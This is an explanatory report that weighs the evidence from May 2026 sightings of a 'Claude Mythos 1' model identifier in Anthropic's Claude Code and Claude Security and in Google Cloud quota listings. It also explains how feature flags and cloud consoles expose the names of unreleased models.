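# The "Claude Mythos 1" preview references of May 2026: what was found and what was released

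## Claude Mythos Preview, model identifiers and the kinds of release

"Claude Mythos 1" is the name of an AI model that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude language models, never released under that name. The name became public on 23 May 2026, when Testing Catalog, a news site about unreleased software features, reported that Anthropic was preparing the model for its products Claude Code and Claude Security. The site gave the model's identifier as "claude-mythos-1-preview". Anthropic already had a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which it was withholding from the general public because it judged the model's skill at breaking into software too dangerous. If the new name meant a wider release, anyone with an account would soon be able to use that model.

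Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose model whose coding ability also makes it good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Until then, Anthropic's strongest models had been called Opus. *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, rated it "significantly more capable" than Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 followed on 16 April, and Anthropic described it as "less broadly capable" than Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the company's own benchmark chart also showed this gap. In May 2026, only organisations that Anthropic had selected could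 use Mythos Preview, under terms that restricted them to security work. They had access through Project Glasswing, a programme that started with eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic uses "Mythos-class" for any model of about this capability, whatever its product name.

The two products in the May report had very different audiences. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and changing software. A developer describes a task, and the program reads and edits files and runs commands. Individual programmers and companies use it, either on their own machines or in a browser.

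Claude Security scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. The customer picks a code repository, and the model traces how data moves between the parts of the program. A second stage checks each finding before an analyst sees it. The analyst gets estimates of the flaw's severity and the model's confidence that it exists, along with instructions for a fix, which can be opened in Claude Code. The product began in February as a research preview named Claude Code Security. On 30 April, Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) announced that it was open to all customers of Claude Enterprise, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic announces Claude Security public beta to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes as the subscription for large organisations. Smaller teams and individual subscribers were to follow "soon", but were still waiting when Testing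 Catalog's *Anthropic prepares Mythos 1 for Claude Code and Claude Security* appeared three weeks later. The scans used Opus 4.7. Even if Anthropic had put a Mythos model into Claude Security that week, only Enterprise customers could have used it there.

### Reading a model identifier

When a developer's program sends a request to Claude, one field contains the model identifier, which specifies which model should answer and has to match exactly. People mostly see a friendlier display name. For example, the model listed in the menu as "Opus 4.7" is "claude-opus-4-7" in a request.

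Anthropic publishes its rules for model identifiers in *Model IDs and versioning*. Since the 4.6 generation, an identifier consists of the word "claude", a family name such as "opus", a major version number and, where there is one, a minor version number. Earlier identifiers also ended in a date. Each identifier refers to one fixed version of a model, and an updated model gets a new one. Except for the identifier from the May report, the examples below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a table of current and retired models, and AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*, the model's page in the documentation for Amazon's cloud service Bedrock.

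| Model | Identifier | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.0 | claude-instant-1.0 | family name, then version |
| Claude Opus 3 | claude-3-opus-20240229 | version, family name, date |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | family name, version, date |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | claude-opus-4-7 | family name, version |
| Claude Mythos Preview | claude-mythos-preview | family name, "preview" |
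| Claude Mythos Preview on Bedrock | anthropic.claude-mythos-preview | the same, with the maker's name in front |
| "Mythos 1", as reported in May | claude-mythos-1-preview | family name, "1", "preview" |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | claude-mythos-5 | family name, version |

In the identifier reported in May, "Claude" is the product line and "mythos" is the family. Of all the models in Anthropic's table, only Mythos Preview has "preview" in its identifier, and that model never went on general sale. Anyone who took the reported identifier literally would therefore have expected another restricted release. The official Mythos Preview identifier lacks the version number that the published pattern calls for and ends in "preview", which the pattern does not provide for. The reported identifier has a version number but also ends in "preview".

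The "1" is most simply read as a major version number, because it sits where the naming pattern puts one. Under Anthropic's rule, a new identifier ought to mean a new version of the model, so "claude-mythos-1-preview" would be a successor to the April model. It could also be the April model under a tidier name, which would leave room for a Mythos 2. The rule allows this because it only prevents one identifier from covering two versions. Anthropic has already let two identifiers point to one version, as with the short aliases for its older dated models.

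A third possibility is that the digit was a catalogue number unrelated to the model, though its position makes this less likely. Bedrock identifiers ended in "-v1" or "-v1:0" up to Opus 4.6, and Microsoft's cloud catalogue entry for the April model, *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)* (2026), lists "Version: 1" although the identifier in its sample request has no number. These numbers come at the end of an identifier or outside it, whereas the "1" in the May report was in the middle. Testing Catalog also reported "Mythos 1" as the display name, which makes a catalogue number even less likely.

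If the "1" was a version number, it was an unusual choice, because Anthropic has not started a new family at 1 since Claude Instant. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus all started at version 3, matching the Claude generation of the time, and the Mythos model of June 2026 was version 5. The newest Opus in May 2026 was 4.7, so a "Mythos 1" that month would have broken the pattern. This is some reason to suspect that "Mythos 1" was a working name, but it doesn't prove it.

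### How the name of an unreleased model gets out

Programmers often add unfinished work to a product long before customers are meant to see it. They hide it with feature flags, which are named switches in the code that show a feature to some users and hide it from the rest. In *AoAD2 Practice*, part of a textbook on software development, James Shore distinguishes deploying code, which puts it on customers' machines, from releasing it, which lets customers use it. Model names mostly leak from code that has been deployed but not released.

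An invented example shows the steps. Suppose a firm sells a chat program with one model, Wren 3, and is testing another, Heron 1. A programmer adds Heron to the menu of models:

```
menu = [
  { label: "Wren 3",  id: "wren-3" },
  { label: "Heron 1", id: "heron-1-preview", showIf: "heron_menu" }
]
```

The firm publishes its weekly update, and every customer's browser downloads the file with both lines in it. When a customer opens the menu, the program looks up the switch "heron_menu" for that person. The lookup can depend on details such as the user's country or account number, according to arc42, a reference site for software architects. For nearly everyone the switch is off, and the menu shows only Wren. But the downloaded file still contains the word "Heron", and anyone can read it with the browser's built-in developer tools, along with the identifier and any description the programmer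 wrote for the menu. The same is true of installed programs, such as the version of Claude Code that runs on a developer's own machine.

The firm could have prevented this. Martin Fowler, a writer on software design, points out in *Feature Flag* (2010) that if a team sets a switch when it builds the program, the hidden code never enters the published file. Most of the switches Fowler had heard of were instead set when the program runs. He also mentions two ordinary mistakes: programmers forget to put a new feature behind its switch, so it appears to users, and they leave old switches in the code long after anyone remembers their purpose, so a name in the code may belong to a plan the company has dropped.

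Suppose someone at the firm turns the switch on for staff and, by mistake, for two per cent of customers too. Those customers see "Heron 1" in the menu for an hour. Choosing it sends "heron-1-preview" to the server, which checks whether the account has permission. If it doesn't, the customer gets an error message and can't use the model, but can still take a screenshot of the menu.

Many programs get the list of models for their menu from a server each time they start, so there is nothing to find in the downloaded code beforehand. Anthropic offers outside developers a service that returns such a list, with each model's identifier and a "human-readable name". A wrong setting on the server shows the name to customers immediately, and a correction removes it just as fast. Testing Catalog once reported an entry called "Agent with truncation" in a list of test models inside OpenAI's ChatGPT and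 labelled it a "mistake rollout".

Cloud companies are the remaining route. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude models, and model names appear in each company's catalogue pages, permission lists and quotas, which are caps on how much a customer may use in a given time. One quota in Google Cloud's *Quotas for Anthropic Claude models*, for instance, is named "anthropic-claude-opus". Customers looking through such a list in the cloud console, the website where they manage their accounts, can see models they aren't allowed to use. A list can also omit a model that some customers can use. Google Cloud's public list of Claude models had no Mythos entry in September 2026, although the company had offered Mythos Preview to chosen customers since April.

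Testing Catalog, a site founded by Alexey Shabanov and run by him from Berlin, collects such traces. According to its *About us* page, it began in 2014 as a community of people who tried out unfinished Android apps, and turned to news about unreleased features in 2018. Its contributors now search AI products' public builds and the files sent to users, note changes in the interface, and take tips from readers. The site labels a finding "confirmed" if there is an official announcement or public documentation, "testing" if the feature appears in experiments or has limited access, and "rumor" if it has no official confirmation. The site sets these standards itself, and the page gives no figure for how often its reports have proved correct. A Testing Catalog report is good evidence that somebody saw a piece of text, but any account of what the company meant by it is the site's interpretation,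 which has a separate label, "analysis".

### From internal test to general availability

Mythos Preview went through the early stages of a release in about six weeks, and Anthropic published some of the dates. Staff first spent 24 hours checking whether an early version was safe to run on the company's own systems. Wide internal use began on 24 February 2026. Outside testers, including government bodies, examined the model for dangerous abilities, and some partners had already worked with it for several weeks when Anthropic announced it on 7 April. From then on it was in what this report calls a gated preview, meaning early access for customers the provider has approved one by one.

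The companies use different terms for this stage. AWS and Microsoft list Mythos Preview as a "gated research preview". Google called it a "Private Preview" for "a select group" of customers (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Claude Mythos Preview*). The word "preview" alone is looser. Google Cloud cut its launch stages from four to two in 2020, leaving Preview and General Availability (*And then there were two*, 2020). An ordinary Preview there is a product "ready for testing by customers", often after a public announcement. Google Cloud still describes a more closed stage, early access, which is by invitation only and whose features "are not guaranteed to be released".

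A product sometimes goes through a public beta between its gated preview and its full release. Claude Security's public beta, for example, was open only to Enterprise customers, any of whom could switch it on. The last stage is general availability, when any customer who signs up can use the product without individual approval. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, written for the June 2026 releases, makes the same distinction, between models that are "generally available" and models in "limited availability to approved customers".

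Text in downloaded code could appear at any of these stages, or be left over from a cancelled release. A programmer may write a menu label during internal testing, to let approved customers select the model, or in the week before a public launch. A menu entry that a few users see briefly narrows the possibilities only a little. Somebody has switched it on in the live product, which makes a cancelled release less likely, but it may have been meant for employees, approved customers or the first wave of a general release. If the model answers, it is running on a server somewhere, as Mythos Preview had been since February.

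An entry in a cloud console is stronger evidence in one respect, because another company has made a record of the model. It suggests a release, past or planned, to at least some outside customers, but doesn't show how many. Both AWS and Microsoft had public pages for Mythos Preview, with sample code for calling it, but almost nobody who could read those pages could use the model. A successful request from an ordinary account that nobody at Anthropic had approved would establish general availability.

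## The report of 23 May 2026: what was found in Claude Code and Claude Security

Testing Catalog (2026) published its article at 22:59 UTC on Saturday 23 May and updated it 29 minutes later. The site also posted the news on X that day. The article and the post contain four findings: the identifier "claude-mythos-1-preview", a model called "Mythos 1" that some users briefly saw in Anthropic's interface, a new string (text stored in a program's code) about access to Mythos, and a redesigned dashboard for Claude Security. Testing Catalog inferred from these that Anthropic was preparing Mythos 1 for Claude Code and Claude Security, but gave no release date.

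The headline and X post stated the inference more firmly than the body of the article did. In the body, Anthropic "appears to be" moving Mythos towards broader availability, and "signals now point to" the two products. The headline has no such hedge, and the line under it mentions a "public release". The X post also states without hedging that Mythos 1 "is being prepared for a release on Claude Code and Claude Security". Divya (2026) and *Anthropic Says Mythos Isn’t Public Yet. ‘Mythos 1’ Keeps Appearing Anyway* (Geryani, 2026) both embedded the post, so their readers saw the conclusion before the findings behind it.

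### The identifier

Testing Catalog quoted the identifier exactly but did not explain where it had found it. It may have come from a menu, a downloaded file or a list from Anthropic's server. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, said the identifier appeared in Anthropic's source code and in the Claude Security interface, while Geryani described it as a label on the model's entry in Claude Code. Testing Catalog's wording, "a product called Mythos 1, carrying a preview label", does not confirm either account.

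Without a location, the identifier is hard to check. Someone with old copies of Claude Code would not know which version to search, or whether the text was ever in that program. If the quotation is accurate, someone at Anthropic had given a Mythos model a different identifier from the one approved customers were using ("claude-mythos-preview" in Microsoft's sample request). That would be evidence of new work on Mythos, even if only a change of name. The word "preview" is the only hint about who would get the model, and it suggests a restricted group.

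### The entry in the interface

According to Testing Catalog, "some users" could temporarily see the model "in the UI". The site did not name or count these users or mention their account type. Pictures support this finding. The article includes an image captioned "Mythos 1", the X post had a picture attached, and Geryani's account of the sighting includes an image he credited to an X user called chetaslua. Divya also referred to screenshots shared online.

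Screenshots are decent evidence, but anyone can edit the text of a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot. Several screenshots from unconnected people would be much harder to fake, but none of the reports gives the number of screenshots. Even a genuine screenshot doesn't show whom Anthropic wanted to see the menu entry. If the person who took it worked for a Project Glasswing partner, the menu may have been displaying the entry as intended.

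Where the entry appeared is less certain than most retellings suggest. Testing Catalog wrote "in the UI" in the article and "on Claude" in the post. Claude is also the name of Anthropic's general chat product, so neither phrase places the entry in Claude Code. In *Claude Mythos 1*, a post on the blog of the AI company WaveSpeed, Dora (2026) nevertheless credited Testing Catalog with a sighting in "the Claude Code UI". ITdaily's *Anthropic prepares Claude Mythos for rollout in Claude Code and Claude Security* used "the Claude UI". The location matters because an entry in the ordinary chat menu would suggest plans for a wider audience than an entry in a tool for programmers.

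None of the reports describes anyone choosing "Mythos 1", sending it a prompt and getting a reply. The pictures therefore support only the claim that Anthropic's live product briefly showed the name to at least a few user accounts.

### The access string

The string is the most informative of the four findings because it is a complete phrase and names the products: "Access to the Claude Mythos model in Claude Code and Claude Security." Testing Catalog reported that it had recently been added to "the source code" but did not identify the program, the file or the date of the change. The site mentioned new "strings" but quoted only this one.

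It is also unclear whether anyone else found the line. In *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Briefly Surfaces Online After Restricted Access Claims*, Munene credited Testing Catalog with the discovery. Divya attributed it to unnamed users who claimed to have seen "backend code references". "Backend" is probably the wrong word, since it normally means code that runs on a company's own servers, which outsiders can't read.

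The phrase is meant for people to read, unlike the identifier, which is for programs. Software companies often describe a permission or a benefit as "access to" something. The phrase could be the description beside a checkbox that lets an administrator give colleagues a feature, or a line in the list of what a subscription includes. Either way, access would depend on something, such as the administrator's decision or the customer's plan.

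The string contains neither "1" nor "preview", so "the Claude Mythos model" could be the April model, its successor or whichever Mythos model was current. Testing Catalog connected the string with the identifier, which is reasonable because the two surfaced at about the same time, but the quoted words don't show that the model was "Mythos 1".

Geryani compared the string to "integration copy", the text a company writes when it is getting a feature ready for users. That fits a phrase with two product names in it, but a programmer can write such a line long before a launch. Dora similarly pointed out that the menu entry doesn't show that the model is ready, that it has passed its safety evaluations or that anyone has decided on a price.

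A later release matched the string's wording, but only for scanning. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Claude Security scans for Enterprise customers now ran on Claude Mythos 5, with no separate add-on to buy. Customers who then used Claude Code to fix a flaw did so with whichever models their organisation already had there.

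### The dashboard

Testing Catalog described the new Claude Security dashboard as unfinished. The dashboard would show vulnerabilities found by scans, charts covering the past seven and thirty days, and more detailed results from triage, the sorting of findings by urgency. Testing Catalog published images captioned "Claude Security" but did not explain whether it saw the page in a working account or reconstructed it from hidden code.

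Nothing in this description involves Mythos. Claude Security had been in public beta for three weeks, using Opus 4.7, and Dora cited Anthropic's figure of more than 2,100 vulnerabilities patched with it in that time. Customers with that many results need a page to keep track of them, whichever model does the scanning. Testing Catalog itself gave a commercial reason for the redesign, saying it would bring the product closer to rival security suites, which already showed customers their scan history.

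Geryani went further and concluded that nobody does this kind of work on a product that "isn't moving toward broader availability". But Claude Security had already become more widely available on 30 April, so there was an obvious reason to redesign it even without a new model. Testing Catalog also found "no indications yet" that the product would move beyond enterprise customers. The dashboard is therefore almost no evidence about Mythos, though it is good evidence of investment in Claude Security.

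Anthropic had a second dashboard at the time that is easy to confuse with this one. techyes' *Anthropic is making the security tools it’s used with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) mentions a published list of flaws in open-source software found through Mythos Preview. That list covered Anthropic's own research, while the Claude Security page was for customers checking their own code.

### The "traces" on Google Cloud and AWS

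Testing Catalog linked the identifier only to Claude Code and Claude Security. It wrote that "traces of the model" had surfaced on Google Cloud and AWS "through vulnerability discovery programs", but it quoted no identifier or string from either. Such traces were unsurprising, because Anthropic had been offering Mythos Preview to Glasswing partners through both companies' cloud services since April. Mint also kept the cloud traces separate from the identifier. Divya added that the traces had disappeared quickly each time, and Geryani added that Anthropic had removed them, but neither detail is in Testing Catalog's article.

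### Later accounts of a switch in Claude Code

Over the next few days, several writers described a Mythos "toggle", or switch, in Claude Code, though Testing Catalog had not used that word. Windows Report's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Appears in Public Claude Tools Ahead of Possible Launch*, which retells an article by the security news site BleepingComputer, reports that some users noticed a temporary switch in Claude Code and others found references in Claude Security. OffSeq's *Anthropic’s restricted Claude Mythos model may be coming to Claude Code*, an automated summary of the same article from 26 May, reports that the model itself appeared in public versions of both products.

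Three other accounts give dates. The blog essay *Claude Mythos* (2026) dates a switch in the public builds of Claude Code and Claude Security to "around 23 May". AI Scroll's *Claude Mythos Nears Release, Eyes on Performance* reports that the Mythos name appeared in the Claude application on 24 May and disappeared "hours later". Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic's Mythos Model Surfaced in Claude Code CLI* (2026) dates a switch in Claude Code to 25–26 May and gives the switch a different label.

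| Account | Date of the appearance | Place | Name shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing Catalog | no later than 23 May | "the UI"; "on Claude" | Mythos 1 |
| *Claude Mythos* | around 23 May | Claude Code and Claude Security | claude-mythos-1-preview |
| AI Scroll | 24 May | the Claude application | claude-mythos-1-preview |
| Windows Report | none given | Claude Code, with references in Claude Security | claude-mythos-1-preview |
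| Tech Jacks Solutions | 25–26 May | Claude Code | Claude Mythos Preview |

The dates of 23 and 24 May are easy to reconcile. Testing Catalog wrote about the entry in the past tense, so it had appeared and disappeared by 23:28 UTC on 23 May, when the site updated the article. By then it was already 24 May in Asia and in Berlin, where Testing Catalog is based. AI Scroll may have used a local date or the date on which the news spread.

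The dates of 25–26 May can't belong to the same event, because the option had already vanished on 23 May. Either Mythos surfaced twice or somebody got the date wrong, and a mistake seems more likely. Tech Jacks Solutions relied on a single personal blog by a developer and rated its own verification "partial". BleepingComputer's article was online by 26 May, so the blogger may have dated the event by the news coverage. If Mythos did surface twice, Anthropic may have added the second option for Glasswing partners, because its label, "Claude Mythos Preview", was the official name of a model they could already use.

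None of these accounts quotes Anthropic or any of its employees on the sighting. Tech Jacks Solutions wrote that the company had not commented publicly, and Munene called it an "alleged product leak". VPNCentral's *Anthropic prepares broader Claude Mythos release after Project Glasswing security push* added that Anthropic had given no price, subscription tier or usage limit for a model with that label. Some writers stated that Anthropic "pulled" the option, but users saw only that it was gone. They could not tell whether somebody had corrected a mistake or a planned test had ended on schedule.

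### A public release, partner access, a mistake or a placeholder

The line under Testing Catalog's headline interprets the findings as signs of a coming public release. The menu entry is consistent with that interpretation, and so is the string's mention of Claude Code, which individual programmers use as well as companies. The identifier fits badly, because "preview" pointed to another restricted release. The string is also narrow for a general launch, since it leaves out the chat product and the service for outside developers, and only Enterprise customers could use Claude Security, the other product it names.

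Geryani counted this as the third time Mythos had surfaced where it shouldn't have, which looked to him less like an accident than an unannounced rollout in stages or quiet testing in live products. But the three appearances have little in common. One was the cloud traces, which appeared in places where partners had official access. Another came in April, when outsiders reportedly got into Mythos through a third-party vendor by guessing the model's web address, as *Claude Mythos* recounts. Neither involved Anthropic preparing a product for customers.

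Tech Jacks Solutions' *Five Months of Mythos Signals* (2026) also finds a pattern, but uses it to argue against a sudden general release. It presents the switch as the fifth step in a deliberate rollout that began in January and would lead to a larger Project Glasswing or a similar restricted programme. But all five events in its timeline fall between 11 and 25 May. The first four are Mythos's discovery of a flaw in the widely used data-transfer program curl, an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a briefing for the Financial Stability Board, and the opening of vulnerability data to third parties. These events spread knowledge of the model and its findings, but did not give more people access to the model. More usefully, the article separates technical readiness from permission to release.

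Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public on 9 June, 17 days after the Testing Catalog article (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The May findings may not have been about this release. The public model was called Claude Fable 5, and *Behold Mythos!* describes Claude Mythos 5 as its less restricted twin. The "Mythos 1" entry could have belonged to the plan for either model, or to neither.

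Access for approved customers explains more of the details, including the word "preview" and the wording of the string. In April, Anthropic had listed its own developer service and three cloud platforms as the ways for partners to reach the model, but not Claude Code or Claude Security, so access through those two products would have needed new text. The timing also fits, since Anthropic's update of 22 May included a plan to add partners, and on 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations. Munene favoured a reading of this kind, "controlled use" inside the two products. ITdaily expected a rollout to enterprise customers, which would be a much larger group.

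This explanation has two problems. If the people who saw the menu entry were not approved customers, something else must have gone wrong for them to see it. Also, the June announcement describes Claude Security as using "our latest public frontier models, like Claude Opus 4.8", and does not mention a Mythos option for the new partners in either Claude Security or Claude Code. If Anthropic had planned such an option in May, it had not announced it by June.

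The best explanation for how briefly the entry was visible is that customers saw an internal test by mistake. A command-line program can have a wrongly set feature flag like any other, although Tech Jacks Solutions objected that Claude Code's command line is "not where you accidentally expose experimental options". In its longer article, Tech Jacks Solutions itself left open whether the switch was "intentional staging or a configuration error". A mistake would explain how the name got out, but not what Anthropic wanted the model entry for. Employees test features that are meant for some group of users, and the string looks like text for customers. The explanation with the fewest extra assumptions is therefore that Anthropic was preparing limited access in the two named products and a wrong setting showed the entry to too many people.

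"Mythos 1" may also have been a temporary name that Anthropic used during development. The odd version number and the missing "1" in the string both suggest this, as does an identifier found later. *Anthropic started red teaming new Mythos models, first results* (TestingCatalog, 2026) reports that "claude-oceanus-v1-p" appeared on 3 June in the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for developers. Outside testers reportedly got access to the model at around the same time. TestingCatalog took it for the next Mythos model and thought the ending marked a preview candidate. Like the identifier from May, it contains a name, a 1 and a sign for "preview". On 9 June, Anthropic released its new Mythos-class models with the number 5. If Oceanus was one of them, Anthropic was using temporary names and numbers for Mythos models that spring.

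However, "Mythos 1" was a readable display name, which an internal placeholder would probably not need, and unlike "Oceanus" it did not obscure which model it referred to. The identifier may not even have referred to a separate model. Dora thought it reasonable to infer that Mythos 1 was a commercial version of Mythos Preview, but noted that Anthropic had never confirmed they were the same model.

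## The Google Cloud and AWS listings

Google Cloud and AWS both announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the same day as Anthropic, so finding the name on either platform after that was not in itself a leak. Six days before Testing Catalog's article, people on X posted screenshots of a Mythos entry in Google Cloud's console. Some sites took the entry as a sign that the model was about to become available to everyone, or already was. Whether the screenshots showed anything new depends on what the two companies were already offering.

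### The April offers

Google Cloud ran its private preview through Vertex AI, its service for running AI models, which it has since renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The announcement was a few sentences long and did not include a region, a price or a way to apply.

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), the model was available in only one region, US East (N. Virginia), and only to organisations on an initial allow-list. AWS account staff would contact those organisations instead of taking applications. Priority went to companies that much of the internet depends on and to maintainers of open-source software.

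Anthropic set the same price on every platform. Up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic would first cover participants' usage. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million it produced (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). This was five times the price of Opus 4.7, according to Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos in Google Cloud* (2026), a blog post from a company that runs AI workshops.

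### The entry of 17 May

The screenshots came from X accounts including AiBattle and AI Leaks and News. Build Fast with AI, whose report is the most detailed, spells the entry "base-model-claude-mythos" in one place and "base-model:-claude-mythos" in another, and says the entry had not been visible the day before. The screenshot showed a list filtered for "Mythos", with rate limit options beside the result.

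Those details point to the console's list of quotas and system limits. In Google Cloud's documentation, quotas for Claude models have a field called "base_model", followed by a name such as "anthropic-claude-opus". Both of the blog's spellings look like inexact copies of such a line.

Google's quotas for Claude models cap a customer's requests and tokens per minute. If a program exceeds a cap, Google Cloud normally blocks the request, and the allowance resets a minute later. One service can have many caps, so Google distinguishes them using pairs of names and values, which Google Cloud's *Quota and system limit terminology* calls dimensions. One dimension might give the region and another the model. The screenshots therefore showed the label on a usage cap, not a product page where customers could start using the model.

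A customer can see such a label without having any access. Google's default quota settings exist before a customer requests anything, and the default can be zero. In the thread *Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus quota stuck at "0 to 0"* on Google's developer forum, paying customers complained that they couldn't use Claude models they had already enabled, including Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, because the console would accept only a value "between 0 and 0". One reply said that Google first checks a customer's payment and usage history, and that Anthropic has its own access controls. The person who replied may not work for Google, but the error message customers quoted mentions their "service usage history".

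Build Fast with AI does not give the number beside the Mythos entry, which would have been more useful than the name. A zero would have meant that the account could not use the model. A positive number would have suggested access but not proved it, and its meaning would have depended on whether the account belonged to a Glasswing partner.

The entry's sudden appearance is also weaker evidence than it seems. Approved customers had been able to use Mythos Preview on Google Cloud for almost six weeks, so Google probably already had limits for them. The change on 17 May may have been in who could see those limits. In a similar case, described in the forum thread *Automatically-generated 0-value compute quotas*, a customer thought that a failed attempt to start a Google virtual machine had created a quota of zero. The person who replied said that the zero had always been there and the attempt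 had only made it visible, and put this down to a bug in the console.

Google may also have been preparing for more users. In *Claude Opus 4.7 is releasing by*, a post for the model reseller CometAPI, Anna (2026) stated that Google sets up servers, billing and rate limits before it announces a model. This is plausible, since a model would be hard to launch without rate limits. But any additional users could equally have been approved organisations, such as those that joined Project Glasswing in June.

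### The missing word "preview"

Build Fast with AI described the "Preview" label as "gone", and other sites wrote that Google had removed it. But the same accounts reported that the entry was new, and if it wasn't in the console on 16 May, Google couldn't have removed a label from it. The screenshots could show only that Google had named the entry without the word "Preview".

Google may have had a reason to do that unrelated to any launch. For Claude models launched after 26 May 2026, Google Cloud uses one shared quota per model family, which it calls a lineage, on its global and multi-region services. These quotas are named "anthropic-claude-opus", "anthropic-claude-sonnet", "anthropic-claude-haiku" and "anthropic-claude-fable", with no version number or launch stage. The "claude-mythos" entry, which appeared nine days before the cut-off, has the same form. Under the older system each model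 had its own quota, with names like "anthropic-claude-opus-4-7", so an entry for the April model would probably have ended in "preview".

This is an inference that Google has not confirmed, and Google's public list of lineages has no Mythos entry. If it is right, the missing "preview" is no more evidence of a release than the missing version number is. A shared quota might still be a faint sign that Google expected more than one Mythos model, because it is most useful when a family has several versions.

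Google also leaves out the word "preview" elsewhere. A 2 June entry in Google Cloud's release notes, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), refers to "models like Claude Mythos and Opus", at a time when the only Mythos model Anthropic had announced was the restricted preview. Google lists the launch stage on a separate line of each model's documentation page. The page for Opus 4.7, for instance, gives it as "GA" (general availability).

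Claude Mythos 5, released in June, is the clearest evidence against inferring much from the name. Neither its name nor its identifier includes "preview", but AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* classes it as a Preview with limited access, and Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* marks it "limited availability".

Some sites nevertheless reported a full release. The gentic.news article *Claude Mythos Goes GA in Google Cloud Console, Drops Preview Label*, which was AI-generated and based on a single X post, said the model was generally available to Google Cloud's business customers. Google Cloud defines that stage as "open to all customers", but the article gave no example of an ordinary customer using the model. It also told readers to watch for Opus and Sonnet models losing their preview labels in the coming weeks, although Google Cloud had listed Opus 4.7 as generally available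 since 15 April. Geeky Gadgets wrote of the model's "sudden availability" but said the listing might be a "backend oversight".

Build Fast with AI was more careful, judging the entry to be preparation rather than a sign of an imminent launch. It repeated analysts' estimates of limited business access in the second half of 2026 and consumer access in 2027 or later. A Mythos-class model went on general sale sooner, 23 days after the sighting. However, *Claude Fable 5* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced that the model generally available on Google Cloud was Fable, and Google's release notes record no Mythos launch between 20 May and 15 August.

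### The Opus 4.7 precedent

The best argument for taking the entry seriously was the claim that the same thing had happened a month earlier, just before Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Build Fast with AI called it "the same sequence", but later in the article said only that the label changes had "reportedly" occurred, and cited no source for them.

Accounts from April describe a different event. Zendevy (2026), a blog for developers, reported that "base_model: anthropic-claude-opus-4-7" had appeared on Vertex AI's quota page on 16 April. Anna placed the entry under the limit on input tokens per minute for Google's EU servers and credited "multiple users" with finding it. gentic.news' *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 Model Spotted on Google Vertex AI* (2026) described a listing in Google's model catalogue, which an X user had found and shared in a screenshot. It gave the model's name as "Claude 3.5 Opus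 4.7", which is almost certainly wrong because it mixes two generations of Claude.

None of the three accounts mentions a preview label, present or removed. Zendevy and Anna describe a new quota entry, and gentic.news describes a new catalogue listing. All three appear to be based on users' screenshots and posts, since neither Google nor Anthropic had commented. They support only the part of the precedent about the model's name appearing on Vertex AI shortly before a release.

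Even that sighting gave very little warning. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, the date that Zendevy and Anna give for the sighting, though Google's page dates the release to 15 April. Time zones may explain the difference. Anna's post is also dated 15 April, so somebody may have seen the entry that day. Either way, the users may have been watching the launch as it happened. They also already had better evidence, as Zendevy noted that The Information, a technology news site, had reported on 14 April that Anthropic was preparing to launch the model that week.

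The Opus 4.7 quota was news because Google had not offered the model publicly before April. Mythos Preview, however, was already an announced product on Google Cloud with customers, so a quota entry for it would be expected whether or not a wider release was coming.

Zendevy claimed that there was "almost no precedent" for a model staying unreleased for long once it was on Vertex AI. Mythos Preview was a precedent, as Google was running it for selected customers with no sign of a public release. Sonnet 5 was another. Intelligibberish's *Claude Sonnet 5 'Fennec' Spotted in Vertex AI Logs* (2026) reports that a developer, Ben Taleb Jr., sent requests to Google's servers for several model names around the start of February. A made-up name, "claude-sonnet-99", returned the error for a model that doesn't exist, while "Sonnet 5" and "Opus 4.6" returned the error for a model that exists but is restricted.

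This was better evidence than a screenshot because other people could repeat the test. But of the two models with the same error, Opus 4.6 came out within days, on 5 February, while Sonnet 5 didn't reach Google Cloud until 30 June, almost five months later, and may have changed a good deal by then. A trace on Google's servers can therefore be good evidence that a model exists but a poor guide to its release date.

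### The AWS traces

Testing Catalog's remark about traces on AWS is even less well supported. Testing Catalog gave no link, date or screenshot, and the coverage of the Google Cloud entry describes no matching find on AWS. Build Fast with AI mentions AWS only as a place where Glasswing partners could use the April model.

Testing Catalog linked the traces to vulnerability discovery programmes, which fits the April offer. It may have meant AWS's public documentation page for Mythos Preview. If so, "surfaced" was misleading, because AWS had published the page on purpose.

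In early June, that page listed only the AWS region in Virginia. By September, AWS had added Melbourne, but the page still described the model as a gated research preview. The new region alone could have been mistaken for the start of a general release.

### Weighing the listings with the findings of 23 May

The Google Cloud entry slightly strengthens the case that something about Mythos was changing in the second half of May. It appeared in another company's system, so a mistake in Anthropic's products can't explain both this entry and the "Mythos 1" menu entry. The two sightings also came within a week of each other, which would make sense if Anthropic and Google were both preparing for more Mythos users or a new Mythos model.

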